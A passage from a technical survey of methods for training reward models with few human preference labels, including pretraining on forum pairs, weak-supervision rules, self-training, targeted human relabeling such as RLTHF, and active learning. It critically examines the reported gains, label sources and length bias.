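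All of these experiments compare two-stage training with fine-tuning on the human pairs alone, so they measure how much the forum pairs help. Measuring how much the order matters would require training on the same forum and human pairs pooled together, and ideally also in the reverse order.

### Choosing better pretraining pairs, or doing without votes

If the first stage has a lasting effect, the choice of its data matters. *LRHP* started with 849,000 public preference pairs and trained a model to turn each pair into a list of numbers representing its preference. Given a small set of human pairs about helpfulness or harmlessness, it removed public pairs that were too similar to the human set, then selected the 80,000 whose numbers were closest to those of the human pairs. *LRHP* then pretrained a reward model on these 80,000 pairs and fine-tuned the model on the human set.

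In these experiments, the relevance of the pretraining pairs mattered more than their number. With Meta's Llama 3 8B as the starting model, accuracy on helpfulness was 70.5% with the human pairs alone, 71.2% after pretraining on 80,000 random pairs from the pool, and 75.1% after pretraining on the chosen pairs. With another starting model, pretraining on random pairs slightly lowered accuracy. In a test of pretraining sets from 10,000 to 100,000 pairs, 80,000 did better than 100,000, presumably because the last pairs added were a worse match.

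Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, use no preferences in the first stage. They point out that every standard of quality has an opposite that reverses all its rankings, so no large set of preferences is neutral. Their method, POLAR, uses a large collection of language models. For each prompt, one model writes two answers, A₁ and A₂, and a different model writes B₁. The reward model scores a candidate answer given a reference answer, and learns to score A₂ higher than B₁ when A₁ is the reference. The label depends only on whether two answers came from the same model, so it is free and never wrong.

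In the second stage, one language model writes three answers to a prompt and human annotators rank them. The best answer becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. Dou and colleagues describe the human-ranked set as small. After training, the reward model scores each new answer by how close it is to a reference supplied by a person or a strong language model.

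They report that their 7-billion-parameter POLAR model beat the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM by 5.8 points on average at predicting preferences. The comparison probably favors POLAR, which is built to use a reference answer, while WorldPM scores an answer from the prompt alone. A developer who adopts POLAR also has to supply a reference answer for every prompt used in reinforcement learning. If a language model writes those references, its habits enter the reward through them, even if no AI model has labeled any pairs.

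## Extending a small human set with rules or with the model's own labels

WorldPM and POLAR both need a large supply of outside data, forum votes for WorldPM and the output of many language models for POLAR. A developer who has only a few thousand human-labeled pairs and many unlabeled ones can try to extend the human set instead. One way is to look for simple patterns in the human choices and write rules that apply them to new pairs. The other is self-training, in which a reward model learns from the human pairs and then labels the rest. Neither method adds any human judgment, so the extra labels can only apply what the small set already contains to more pairs.

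### Rules that choose an answer or abstain

Weak supervision means training on labels from several noisy sources. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) uses labeling functions as these sources. A labeling function is a short program that takes two answers and either chooses one or abstains. One function chooses the longer answer. Others favor text that is harder to read, repeats more words, sounds more positive or contains more numbers. Some look for offensive words, or for phrases that GPT-4 suggested might mark good or bad answers.

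None of these rules works very well alone. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons, the length rule applied to 89% of pairs and matched the human choice in 52% of those. The rule against offensive words matched the human choice 60% of the time but applied to only 1.3% of pairs.

A label model combines the functions, and it can estimate how accurate each one is without any true labels. Suppose three functions never abstain, and write each output as +1 for the first answer and −1 for the second. If a function is right with probability p, the average product of its output and the true label is a = 2p − 1. If two functions make independent errors, the average product of their outputs is a₁a₂, which the developer can measure directly. Three functions give three such products, and

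a₁² = (a₁a₂)(a₁a₃) / (a₂a₃)

If the measured products are 0.08, 0.12 and 0.06, then a₁² is 0.16 and a₁ is 0.4, so the first function is right 70% of the time. The same calculation gives 60% and 65% for the other two. It assumes that the functions are mostly better than chance. When all three choose the same answer, their odds multiply to 7/3 × 3/2 × 13/7 = 6.5, so the answer is correct with a probability of about 87%. Snorkel, the label model that Hauptvogel and colleagues used, relies on the same idea but handles abstentions and many more functions.

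The calculation goes wrong when functions make the same errors. Long answers repeat more words, so a rule that favors repetition will mostly pick the same answer as a rule that favors length, and the calculation would count the same evidence twice. Something like this seems to have happened on HH-RLHF. In one run the label model was at least 90% confident on 67,176 of 137,484 pairs. If that confidence had been justified, it would have agreed with people on nearly 70% of all pairs, but it agreed with them on about 53%.

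One of the label model's confident mistakes concerned a question about how to reach the dark web. People preferred a concise answer, but the model chose a longer one with denser prose, more repetition and some of the approved phrases. On another pair, it ranked "What year?" above "1867" as a reply to someone asking when Nebraska joined the union.

### Smaller gains from larger human sets

For three of their four datasets, the researchers kept between 1% and 10% of the original labels and replaced the rest with rule labels. For MT-Bench, a small set labeled mostly by graduate students, they kept all the training labels and applied the rules to newly generated answers. They trained DeBERTa V3, a small model by current standards, with and without the rule labels. The scores below are F1, which is close to accuracy when the two outcomes are about equally common.

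| Source of original labels | Original labels kept | F1 without rule labels | Best F1 with rule labels (number added) | F1 with every rule label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (HH-RLHF) | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 (1,051) | 51.7 |
| People (HH-RLHF) | 2,895 | 53.8 | 54.7 (2,432) | 52.2 |
| People (HH-RLHF) | 7,236 | 56.1 | 56.0 (988) | 51.6 |
| People (HH-RLHF) | 14,472 | 59.5 | 57.7 (956) | 52.1 |
| GPT-4 (UltraFeedback) | 968 | 58.1 | 60.8 (2,106) | 58.8 |
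| GPT-4 (UltraFeedback) | 2,419 | 61.4 | 63.4 (1,890) | 58.6 |
| GPT-4 (UltraFeedback) | 4,838 | 64.3 | 64.7 (476) | 58.3 |
| People (MT-Bench) | 898 | 71.2 | 78.2 (16,622) | 76.0 |

The gain shrinks as the originally labeled set grows. On HH-RLHF, it is 0.9 points with fewer than 3,000 human labels and disappears at 7,236. On the GPT-4 labels, it falls from 2.7 points to 0.4.

Even the 0.9-point gain is doubtful. Hauptvogel and colleagues tried up to 14 amounts of rule labels per row and chose the best by its score on the test set, which favors lucky runs. Adding 956 rule labels to 14,472 human ones lowered the score by 1.9 points. So few labels shouldn't have that large an effect, so chance differences between runs may be as large as the gains.

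Using every rule label was much worse on HH-RLHF. A label that agrees with people 53% of the time carries little information. If its errors were random, it would be worth about (2 × 0.53 − 1)², or 0.0036, of a perfect label, and all 130,248 rule labels in the largest HH-RLHF run would be worth fewer than 500 human ones. The rule labels were pooled with the human labels at equal weight and outnumbered them nine to one.

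How well the rules fit the labels seems to predict the gain better than whether people or an AI made the labels. The label model agreed with the original labels on 53% of HH-RLHF training pairs, 57% of UltraFeedback pairs and 68% of MT-Bench pairs, and the gains rose in the same order. The researchers conclude that rules work better on AI-labeled data than on human-labeled data because human choices are more complex, but the largest gain came on MT-Bench, which people labeled. That seven-point gain is uncertain because the MT-Bench test set has only 386 pairs. The length rule alone agreed with the MT-Bench annotators 70% of the time, so the rules may mostly have taught the reward model that these annotators liked long answers.

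### Letting the reward model label the rest

A reward model trained on the human pairs should be a better labeler than a list of rules. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, used one as follows:

1. Train a model on the labeled pairs. Their version reads both answers together and gives a probability that each is the better one.
2. Have it label all the unlabeled pairs.
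3. Keep only the labels in which its confidence is at least 80%, and add them to the original labeled pairs.
4. Train again on the combined set, starting from the same language model as before, and repeat.

In one experiment, researchers hid most of the labels in a set of about 700,000 public preference pairs. Llama 3 8B, trained on 43,750 labeled pairs (one sixteenth of the set), scored 68.8% on RewardBench. Three rounds of self-training raised this to 79.0%, then 82.8%, then 84.2%. Training on all the labels gave 86.2%.

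A quarter of the labels gave 83.7% without self-training. Self-training therefore replaced about 131,000 labels, the difference between a quarter and a sixteenth of the set, rather than fifteen sixteenths of it. That is still a large saving if people would have provided the labels.

Google's Gemma 2B improved from 52.4% to 62.5%, compared with 65.8% when trained on all the labels, but it started with 175,000 labeled pairs and barely improved after the second round. He et al. say a limitation is that the method depends on the starting model, since a weak one may label badly and pass on its errors.

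Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, used a similar loop with far fewer labels and no separate reward model. They started with 2,000 labeled pairs, or 3.3% of the 60,000 in their copy of UltraFeedback, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model to make preferred answers more likely. The model then wrote two answers to each new prompt, and the method labeled as better the one whose probability had risen more during DPO training. Three rounds covered 58,000 new prompts.

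Kim and colleagues tested their models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The Mistral model won 7.7% of comparisons after training on the 2,000 pairs and 21.1% after three rounds. A similar model trained on the full set won 10.0%. Two rounds raised the win rate, corrected for answer length, by 2.5 points with a seed of about 500 labels and by 7.2 points with a seed of either 2,000 or 6,000. The accuracy of Hauptvogel's rules barely changed with the number of labels, but here a larger seed also produces a better labeler.

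### Who labeled the seed

Both papers present their method as a way to save human labels, but most of their seed labels probably didn't come from people.

The 2,000 labels that Kim and colleagues call human came from GPT-4, which rated every answer in the UltraFeedback dataset (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). The Mistral experiment therefore used no human preference labels. GPT-4 also judged the final test, so the result shows that 2,000 of its judgments can spread through a much larger set, as judged by GPT-4, but doesn't show that human preferences can. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback alone agreed with people on an average of 66.8% of pairs across four human-labeled sets.

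He and colleagues drew on eight public datasets. According to *RLHF Workflow* (2024), which describes the same mixture, GPT-4 labeled four of them (523,689 pairs, about 66%), paid or recruited annotators labeled three (179,401 pairs, about 23%), and Reddit votes supplied the labels for the other (93,301 pairs). These add up to somewhat more than the 700,000 pairs that He and colleagues used, so their proportions may differ a little. If they chose the seed at random, only about 10,000 of its 43,750 labels came from human annotators.

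The largest fine-tuning set in the WorldPM experiments, the RLHFlow collection of about 800,000 pairs, probably also had mostly AI labels. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists these eight datasets, with the same sizes, as the contents of that collection, so the same count should apply.

### How a preference for long answers can feed itself

In self-training, confirmation bias occurs when a model's errors become its own training labels. Suppose a developer has 500 human-labeled pairs, each with a long answer and a short one. The long answer is better by 0.8 points of score in half the pairs, and the short one is better by the same amount in the other half. The annotators skimmed and chose the long answer 378 times. A reward model that judges quality correctly but adds a fixed bonus for the longer answer will learn a bonus of about 1.3 points from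 these labels.

The model now labels 10,000 new pairs with the same mix. When the long answer is better, the model scores it 0.8 + 1.3 = 2.1 higher, with 89% confidence. When the short answer is better, the model still scores the long one higher, by 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5, but with only 62% confidence. A filter that keeps only labels with at least 80% confidence keeps 5,000 of them. These labels are all correct, and they all favor the long answer.

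If retraining on the 500 human pairs and the 5,000 new ones changes only the length bonus, the bonus rises from 1.3 to about 3.1. The model then gives the long answer a 91% chance of being better even when it is worse. In the next round, all 10,000 labels pass the filter although half are wrong, and retraining again raises the bonus to about 4.7.

This is close to the worst case, because a real reward model can change more than the bonus. In the 5,000 kept pairs the better answer is also the longer one, so the model could fit them by giving more weight to quality. If it can adjust both weights freely, the long answer's lead in the other 5,000 pairs stays at 0.5, so the model still ranks those pairs wrongly but the error doesn't grow.

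Both patterns appear in He and colleagues' results. They describe RewardBench's Chat category as biased towards long answers and its Chat Hard category as biased towards short ones. PairRM, a small reward model that they self-trained with no labels, improved slightly on Chat, from 90.2% to 91.5%, but fell from 53.3% to 43.0% on Chat Hard. Llama 3 8B rose from 40.8% to 64.0% on Chat Hard, then fell to 59.2% in the final round. He and colleagues attribute the difference to model size, which fits the example, since a larger model can use more features besides length to predict a label.

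The AlpacaEval results of Kim and colleagues also suggest that responses grew longer. Their Mistral model gained 13.5 points in raw win rate over the version trained on the seed alone, but 6.4 points after AlpacaEval's correction for length. With Llama 3 8B, the raw gain was 9.5 points and the corrected gain was 0.9.

### What filtering and repeated rounds repair

Filtering removes labels where the model's probability is close to 0.5. He and colleagues say this is necessary because training on all of a model's own labels would give back the same model. That is exactly true if the labels are soft, meaning the model's own probabilities, because the Bradley-Terry loss is then already at its minimum. In the example, the bonus would stay at 1.3. Labels of 0 and 1 do change the model, because they are more confident than its own probabilities.

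Repeated rounds add pairs that the first model was unsure about. In the Llama experiment, the training set grew from about 95,000 pairs in the first round to 352,000 in the third. Gemma became more confident, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely when measured against the hidden labels.

But the filter relies on the model's own confidence, so it can't catch confident errors. In the example it only delayed the wrong labels by one round. Restarting from the original language model doesn't help either, because the wrong labels are still in the training data. The seed labels also lose influence, falling from 46% of Llama's training set in the first round to 12% in the third. A developer could give them more weight, but in the example they contained the length bias themselves, so extra weight would only hold the bonus near 1.3. Correcting the bias takes new labels from people who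 read both answers. Self-improvement without human labels also stalled in an experiment covered in the next section.

### Self-training since 2024

Later methods mostly add checks on the labels. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) describe the spread of wrong labels as one of the main challenges of self-training. They trained a reward model on a million labeled pairs, then ran three rounds of self-training with 500,000 unlabeled pairs each. They kept a label only if it won a majority vote over several runs and passed a confidence threshold. A second model then wrote a justification for each label, and simple rules removed justifications that were too long or badly formed.

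Majority voting removes labels that change from run to run, but it usually won't remove a preference for long answers. The justifications don't help much either, because the second model's task is to argue for whatever label it receives. With Llama 3.1 8B, the finished system beat two ordinary reward models by 10.1 and 6.9 points on RM-Bench, another test of reward models. Those figures combine the effects of self-training and written reasoning, so they don't show how much the unlabeled pairs contributed.

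*ConsistRM* (2026) compares the model's current choice with an average of its labels from earlier rounds. This should steady labels that fluctuate, but a bias present in every round will look consistent.

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, expanded a set of 1,000 human-labeled pairs without labeling new answers. They made variants of each pair by adding small random changes to the numbers a language model uses to represent each answer. A variant of the preferred answer is still labeled as preferred. They prove that it still ranks higher if the preferred answer's original lead is large compared with the added noise and the error in reconstructing the answer. They report that this method produced better reward models than generating text did, and that it generated data 18 times faster. But the variants stay close to the original 1,000 comparisons, so they can't show what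 people would think of a different kind of answer.

*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) labels single answers instead of pairs. It labels an answer good if its score is above a threshold learned from labeled pairs, and bad otherwise. This can mislabel answers because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. Even if a model ranks every pair correctly, there may be no single threshold that separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones.

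*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by penalizing the model when the average score of a labeled pair is far from zero. It builds a reward model for each user from a few of that user's comparisons. It then uses those comparisons, rather than the model's own confidence, to estimate how often an answer with a given score is preferred, and labels a new answer only if the estimate is clearly high or low. With 25 labeled pairs per user from Chatbot Arena, the model predicted real users' choices 83.0% of the time, against 81.3% for the best method that used no unlabeled answers. The gain is small, since results varied by two to three points between runs. The estimates also tend to be too optimistic because they come from pairs that the reward model has just trained on. Held-out pairs would be safer, but with only 25 pairs per user, few can be held out.

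## Sending human annotators to the pairs the AI probably got wrong

Self-training adds no new human judgment. A developer who can afford more human labels will want them on the pairs the AI mislabeled, but doesn't know which those are.

In *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, propose a way to guess which pairs the AI labeled wrongly. In a summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, they claim results "as good as full human annotation" with 6–7% of the human effort.

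### Ranking pairs by score gap

A language model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o in these experiments, labels every pair using a prompt that describes the task and the criteria for a good answer. The researchers then train a reward model on these labels and use it to score both answers in each pair. For each pair, they subtract the score of the answer the language model rejected from the score of the one it preferred, then rank the pairs from the largest difference to the smallest.

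A large positive gap means the label fits the general pattern of GPT-4o's choices. A gap near zero usually means the reward model has no strong basis for preferring either answer. A negative gap means the label contradicts the pattern, so it may be a mistake.

Plotted in order, the gaps fall steeply, flatten out, and fall steeply again. Xu and colleagues call the first bend the elbow and the second the knee, and find both from the slope of the curve. The reflection point is where the gap equals the elbow's gap with a minus sign. If the elbow is at a gap of 3 and the knee at 0.5, the method treats the pairs as follows:

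| Score gap | Position | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | Before the elbow | Keep the AI label |
| 3 to 0.5 | Between elbow and knee | Keep the AI label, except on pairs too close to the knee |
| 0.5 to −3 | Between knee and reflection point | Send to people, starting at −3, until the round's budget runs out |
| Below −3 | Past the reflection point | Flip the AI label without asking anyone |

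At a gap of −3, the reward model gives the AI's label only a 5% chance of being correct. The researchers think labels below this point are so likely to be wrong that having a human check them would be a waste.

A new reward model is trained on the kept pairs and the human-labeled pairs, then ranks the pairs again for the next round. The back-off ratio sets how far from the knee a pair must be for its AI label to be kept. A higher ratio gives cleaner labels but leaves out more of the ambiguous pairs. The default is 60% for the first three rounds, 40% in the fourth, 20% in the fifth, and 10% after that, because the labels get cleaner and variety starts to matter more. The amplification ratio is the number of times each human-labeled pair appears in the training set. The default is four, which has the same effect as multiplying the pair's loss by four and keeps the many AI labels from outweighing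 the few human ones.

Xu and colleagues run this process on a random quarter of the dataset, and humans label 4% of that quarter in each round. The last reward model then labels the whole dataset, and they use those labels to train a language model with DPO.

### Where the accuracy comes from

They tested the method on HH-RLHF, with about 161,000 training pairs, and on TL;DR, a set of about 93,000 choices between summaries of Reddit posts. On HH-RLHF, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the dataset. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%. New reward models trained on the fully relabeled datasets did slightly better, at 91.8% and 89.6%.

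Xu and colleagues report that when humans labeled 6% of the dataset, on HH-RLHF their method gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as labeling randomly chosen pairs, and on TL;DR 5.3 times as much. This implies that random labels gained about one point on HH-RLHF. The method also made the choice of AI labeler less important. The cheaper GPT-4o mini started 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on HH-RLHF and 5.6 behind on TL;DR. After humans labeled 10% of the dataset, it was 0.4 points behind on HH-RLHF and 0.2 ahead on TL;DR.

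An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what they contribute, shows that choosing the right pairs isn't enough. It started from GPT-4o mini's labels and ran for five rounds. By the end, people had labeled 20% of the quarter.

| | HH-RLHF, start | HH-RLHF, round 5 | TL;DR, start | TL;DR, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.0% | 75.7% | 74.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, no back-off or repetition | 75.0% | 75.8% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
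| Full method | 75.0% | 87.7% | 74.7% | 83.7% |

The first row is a form of self-training, which stalls. Surprisingly, in the second row, human labels on a fifth of the training pairs, chosen because the AI most likely got them wrong, raised accuracy by about one point, roughly the same gain as from labeling random pairs in the main experiment.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) may help explain this. It reports training reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping some of the labels at random. It took swapping 16% of the labels to halve the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers for a small model, and 33% for a larger one. If a few more wrong labels barely change a reward model, a few corrected ones may barely change it either. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o's errors are probably less random than the swaps.

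The ablation removes back-off and repetition together, so it doesn't show which matters more. In a separate test that held back-off at 60%, repetition helped most in the early rounds, but runs with less repetition gained more in later rounds. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from dropping doubtful AI labels.

The experiments also don't test random pairs with the same back-off and repetition. As described, the random baseline only adds human labels to the AI ones. The large advantage over it therefore reflects targeting, back-off and repetition combined, and how much the targeting contributes is unknown.

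### Six percent of what

The 6% and 7% are shares of the full datasets, but people labeled pairs only in a quarter of each. The other three quarters received their labels from the final reward model. The human share looks different for each denominator:

| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Human-labeled pairs used | about 9,700 | about 6,500 |
| Share of the full dataset | 6% | 7% |
| Share of the quarter used for the rounds | 24% | 28% |
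| Share of the last round's training examples, counting repeats | at least 56% | at least 61% |

The last row follows from repeating each human-labeled pair four times. In the HH-RLHF quarter, 24 of every 100 pairs have human labels, which makes 96 examples, and the other 76 pairs appear at most once. Human labels therefore had more than half the weight in training the reward model that reached 89.6%. In the earlier example of a judge that favors long answers, human labels needed 39% of the weight to put the two answers in the right order. Here they have more than that even if the developer picks pairs at random.

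The number of human labels, about 9,700, is a better guide to what another project would have to buy than their share of the full dataset. A developer could lower that share to 3% with no extra human work by adding another 161,000 unlabeled pairs to HH-RLHF and letting the final reward model label them. There is a limit to how far the data used in the rounds can be cut, since running them on an eighth of the dataset rather than a quarter lowered the accuracy the method could reach.

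### What stood in for the annotators

When the method called for a human label, the researchers looked up the one already in the dataset instead of collecting a new one. This is sensible because it lets them repeat the process under many settings, but they changed the labels before using them.

According to the appendix, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped every training label that didn't match the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. All the experiments used the flipped versions as ground truth, so their "human" labels are in effect the predictions of that one reward model.

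The accuracy figures therefore measure how well one reward model reproduces another, which is easier than predicting what people chose. Reward models that Lee and colleagues trained on unaltered human labels from the same Anthropic collection matched 72% to 76% of held-out human choices. The method's 89.6% can't be compared directly with those results.

The flips also make each human label more informative than one a developer could buy, because a label that the reward model has checked carries some information from all 161,000 original labels. If the flipped labels were random mistakes, a real annotator would err on 25% of HH-RLHF pairs. By the rule used earlier for rule labels, each of that annotator's labels would be worth (1 − 2 × 0.25)², or a quarter, of a clean one. As a rough estimate, the developer would then need human labels on about 24% of HH-RLHF instead of 6%, and, with 20% errors,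 about 19% of TL;DR instead of 7%.

Real annotators might do even worse on the pairs this method sends them. Xu and colleagues' reason for the flips is that mistaken human labels sit in the same part of the ranking as the hard pairs, so the method would pick them up and spread them through later rounds. They expect annotators with a lighter workload to make fewer mistakes, which is plausible, but they can't test this in an experiment without annotators.

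The flipped labels may also not have been mistakes. A reward model may disagree with a person because the person was careless, or because the person cared about something the model hasn't learned. Reward models can disagree with AI labels at similar rates. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of a sample of GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares methods for cleaning datasets, including more careful ones that average the score gaps of eight reward models or take a vote among several public ones. Both can remove the suspect pairs instead of flipping them.

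### The win rates

The claim that the method beats full human annotation is based on the language models trained at the end. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on good answers, trained it further with DPO on each set of labels, and compared each resulting model with the version before DPO. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the answers to about 4,000 test prompts per dataset. The researchers chose Claude because a GPT model might favor answers shaped by GPT labels, and they told it to value conciseness. The figures are the percentage of comparisons that the DPO model won.

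| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF (GPT-4o) | TL;DR (GPT-4o) | TL;DR (GPT-4o mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 49.2 | 59.2 | 56.4 |
| AI labels, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 | 57.5 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| All dataset labels, after the flips | 55.7 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| All dataset labels, as the annotators gave them | 51.0 | 59.4 | 59.4 |

The last two rows don't depend on the AI labeler, so their TL;DR figures repeat.

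RLTHF beat the flipped human labels by 2.1 to 2.4 points. With 4,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points from chance alone, so these leads are about two standard errors of the difference, before counting variation between training runs. This is suggestive but not strong evidence that using 6% of the human labels is better than using all of them.

Xu and colleagues attribute the result to the back-off, which keeps noisy labels out of the reward model's training, while a fully human-labeled set contains them. But the "human" set in this comparison already excluded every label that a reward model disagreed with, so it contained less noise than their explanation requires.

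The flips mattered more. On HH-RLHF they raised the win rate of the human labels from 51.0% to 55.7%, a gain about twice as large as RLTHF's lead over the flipped set. All of these figures come from one AI judge's preferences, and a later section discusses how well such judges can stand in for people.

### Errors that a score gap can't show

The ranking uses a reward model trained on the AI's labels, so it finds labels that are unusual for that AI. If the AI consistently makes the same mistake, the ranking will pick out its correct labels instead of the wrong ones.

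Suppose again that the short answer A is better than the long answer B by 0.8, but that the judge now treats B's length as worth 4 points. The judge then prefers B in 96% of such pairs, and the reward model learns to score B ahead by 3.2. With the elbow at 3, the pairs labeled B keep their wrong labels because their gap is 3.2. In the other 4%, the judge chose A, so the gap is −3.2 and the method flips the label to B. Every label in the group ends up wrong, and none of the pairs has gone to a human annotator.

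The method includes a check for large misunderstandings. Before the first round, people look at a sample from the top of the ranking that is less than 0.1% of the dataset, or at most 161 pairs on HH-RLHF. If one pair in 20 near the top has this length problem, the sample will contain about eight of them, too few to stand out from ordinary disagreement. Finding the bias would take a larger random sample from the whole ranking, which a later section uses.

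How often this happens depends on the judge. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels were most accurate at the top of the ranking and less accurate further down, so the score gap did separate correct labels from incorrect ones, at least as the flipped dataset defines them.

### Other rules for choosing pairs

Researchers have studied a related question in active learning, where a model helps choose its own training data. They usually assume that there are no AI labels and that each pair is either labeled by a person or not used. The sign of the score gap is not meaningful without an AI label to compare it with, and researchers disagree about which size of gap makes a pair most useful to label.

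*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes et al., 2024) tested an early method for choosing which pairs to label. The current model wrote pairs of answers, and the method requested labels for the pairs in which the model favored one answer most strongly, because a label causes a large correction when the model is confidently wrong. On a task of writing positive film reviews, the win rate with 256 labels was 82%, compared with 76% for randomly chosen pairs. With 768 labels, it was 90% compared with 88%. On summaries, with 512 labels, it was 60% compared with 56%. The models had fewer than a billion parameters, and GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the results, so no people took part.

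In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) want a reward model to rank each pair correctly, so they ask about pairs where it is still unclear which response is preferred. Their practical rule estimates the score gap between the two responses in each pair, with a margin of error, and selects the pair whose margin exceeds the size of its gap by the most. If one pair has a gap of 3 with a margin of 2, and another has a gap of 0.2 with a margin of 0.5, the rule picks the second, because the sign of the first gap is already clear even though its estimate is less precise.

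This can save many labels. For example, suppose there are 100 unrelated comparisons, as in one of their proofs, with 99 clear preferences and one near-tie with a gap of 0.1. A rule that always requests a label for the comparison with the least precise estimate needs on the order of 100/0.1², or 10,000, labels. Their rule needs about 100 + 1/0.1², or 200, leaving out constants and logarithms.

The disagreement is about whether to trust the reward model's score gaps. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label's information about the gap is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability that one response is preferred. This is 0.25 for a tie and about 0.018 for a gap of 4, so if the reward model's gaps are right, a label on a near-tie gives about 14 times as much information. Muldrew and colleagues assume that some of the large gaps are wrong, which is most likely early in training.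 Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, choose varied pairs with moderate gaps.

Labeling near-ties has a practical drawback, because choosing the worse of two almost equally good answers does little harm. Zhao and Jun tested this by having their reward models pick the best of eight answers, with two larger reward models as judges. Their rule did better than all five alternatives, though some of the confidence intervals included zero. They used existing human labels from HH-RLHF, trained only the last layer of the reward model, and did not establish how the choice of pairs affects a language model trained against it.

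Random selection is harder to beat than these results suggest. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a rule modeled on that of Muldrew and colleagues, using newer models and equal label budgets, and found little advantage over random selection. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested active selection on simulated control tasks. With simulated labels, the paper's own active method matched or beat the other methods on most tasks. With crowdsourced labels, none of the active methods beat the random version of the same method. Disagreement among the crowd workers may be the cause, since the paper's method assumes a single consistent annotator.

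In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), reward models that score each step of a solution did clearly better when trained on 256,000 actively selected examples than on 256,000 random ones, with the same annotator labeling both sets. Judging whether a step contains an error is less a matter of taste than choosing the better of two chat answers, so the labels may be more consistent and the selection more useful.

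### Keep, flip or ask, in robotics

A method close to Xu and colleagues' has appeared in robotics. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, train simulated robot arms on tasks such as opening a door. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, compares two short clips of the robot's behavior with a written description of the task and labels one clip as better. The researchers then use the reward model's agreement with that label to decide what to do:

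1. If the reward model finds the label likely enough, they keep it.
2. If the reward model gives the label less than about one chance in 1,000, they flip it.
3. In between, they draw pairs at random and ask for human labels, up to the budget.

The threshold for flipping a label is much higher than in the example above, where a 5% chance was enough. Ghosh and colleagues also use the human labels to retrain part of the vision-language model, so later AI labels improve. RLTHF corrects the labels but leaves its AI labeler unchanged.

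With 1,000 human labels, the method did as well as PEBBLE, an established method that uses only human labels, did with 2,000. Those 1,000 labels were about 3% of the full budget of 30,000. When the researchers reused the adapted vision-language model on a related task, 500 human labels were enough to match PEBBLE's 2,000. A variant that chose pairs at random and didn't filter the AI labels did better than PEBBLE with the same number of labels, but worse than the full method. Because the variant differs from the full method in both respects, this comparison also can't isolate the value of targeting.

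Filtering without any human labels made things worse. The reward model had learned from noisy AI labels, so using it to screen those same labels amplified the errors, in the same kind of feedback loop described in the previous section.

Ghosh and colleagues don't say who supplied the human labels. In simulated control tasks, researchers often get labels from a program that prefers whichever clip earns more of the simulator's true reward, as in the main experiments of *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Such a program makes no mistakes, so if Ghosh and colleagues used one, their 1,000 labels also have fewer errors than real annotators' labels would.

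*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) selects which pairs of clips to send to the AI, rather than which to send to people. Vision-language models often decline to choose between clips that look alike, so *SPEAR* sends them only pairs that are informative and easy to tell apart. The robots succeeded on 88.9% of attempts on average, 23.3 percentage points above the baselines. A developer could combine the two ideas by giving people the pairs that the AI can't tell apart, though people won't be able to tell some of those apart either.

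### Setting the thresholds by measured error

The elbow and the knee depend only on the shape of a curve, so the developer can't use them to tell how many wrong labels remain among the pairs that people never see. Two methods for general data labeling address this in different ways. *ACT as Human* (2025) has a second model estimate the chance that each AI label is wrong, and people review the labels most likely to be wrong, up to a fixed budget. The second model may catch the first model's consistent mistakes if it doesn't make the same ones.

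In *HyPAC*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from an error rate that the developer is willing to accept. They calibrate two thresholds on the AI's uncertainty, which determine whether each item goes to a fast language model, a slower reasoning model or a person. They prove that the final error rate stays within the limit with high probability, and report a 78.5% lower labeling cost on common benchmarks. For preference pairs, the guarantee would cover agreement with whoever labeled the calibration items, so the developer would need real human labels for those items, with none of the labels flipped.

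## Using human labels to guide an AI judge over millions of pairs

In the targeted methods above, each human label replaces the AI label on one pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, released by Skywork AI in July 2025, also puts human-labeled pairs into an AI judge's prompt as examples, so one human label can affect the AI labels on dozens of similar pairs.

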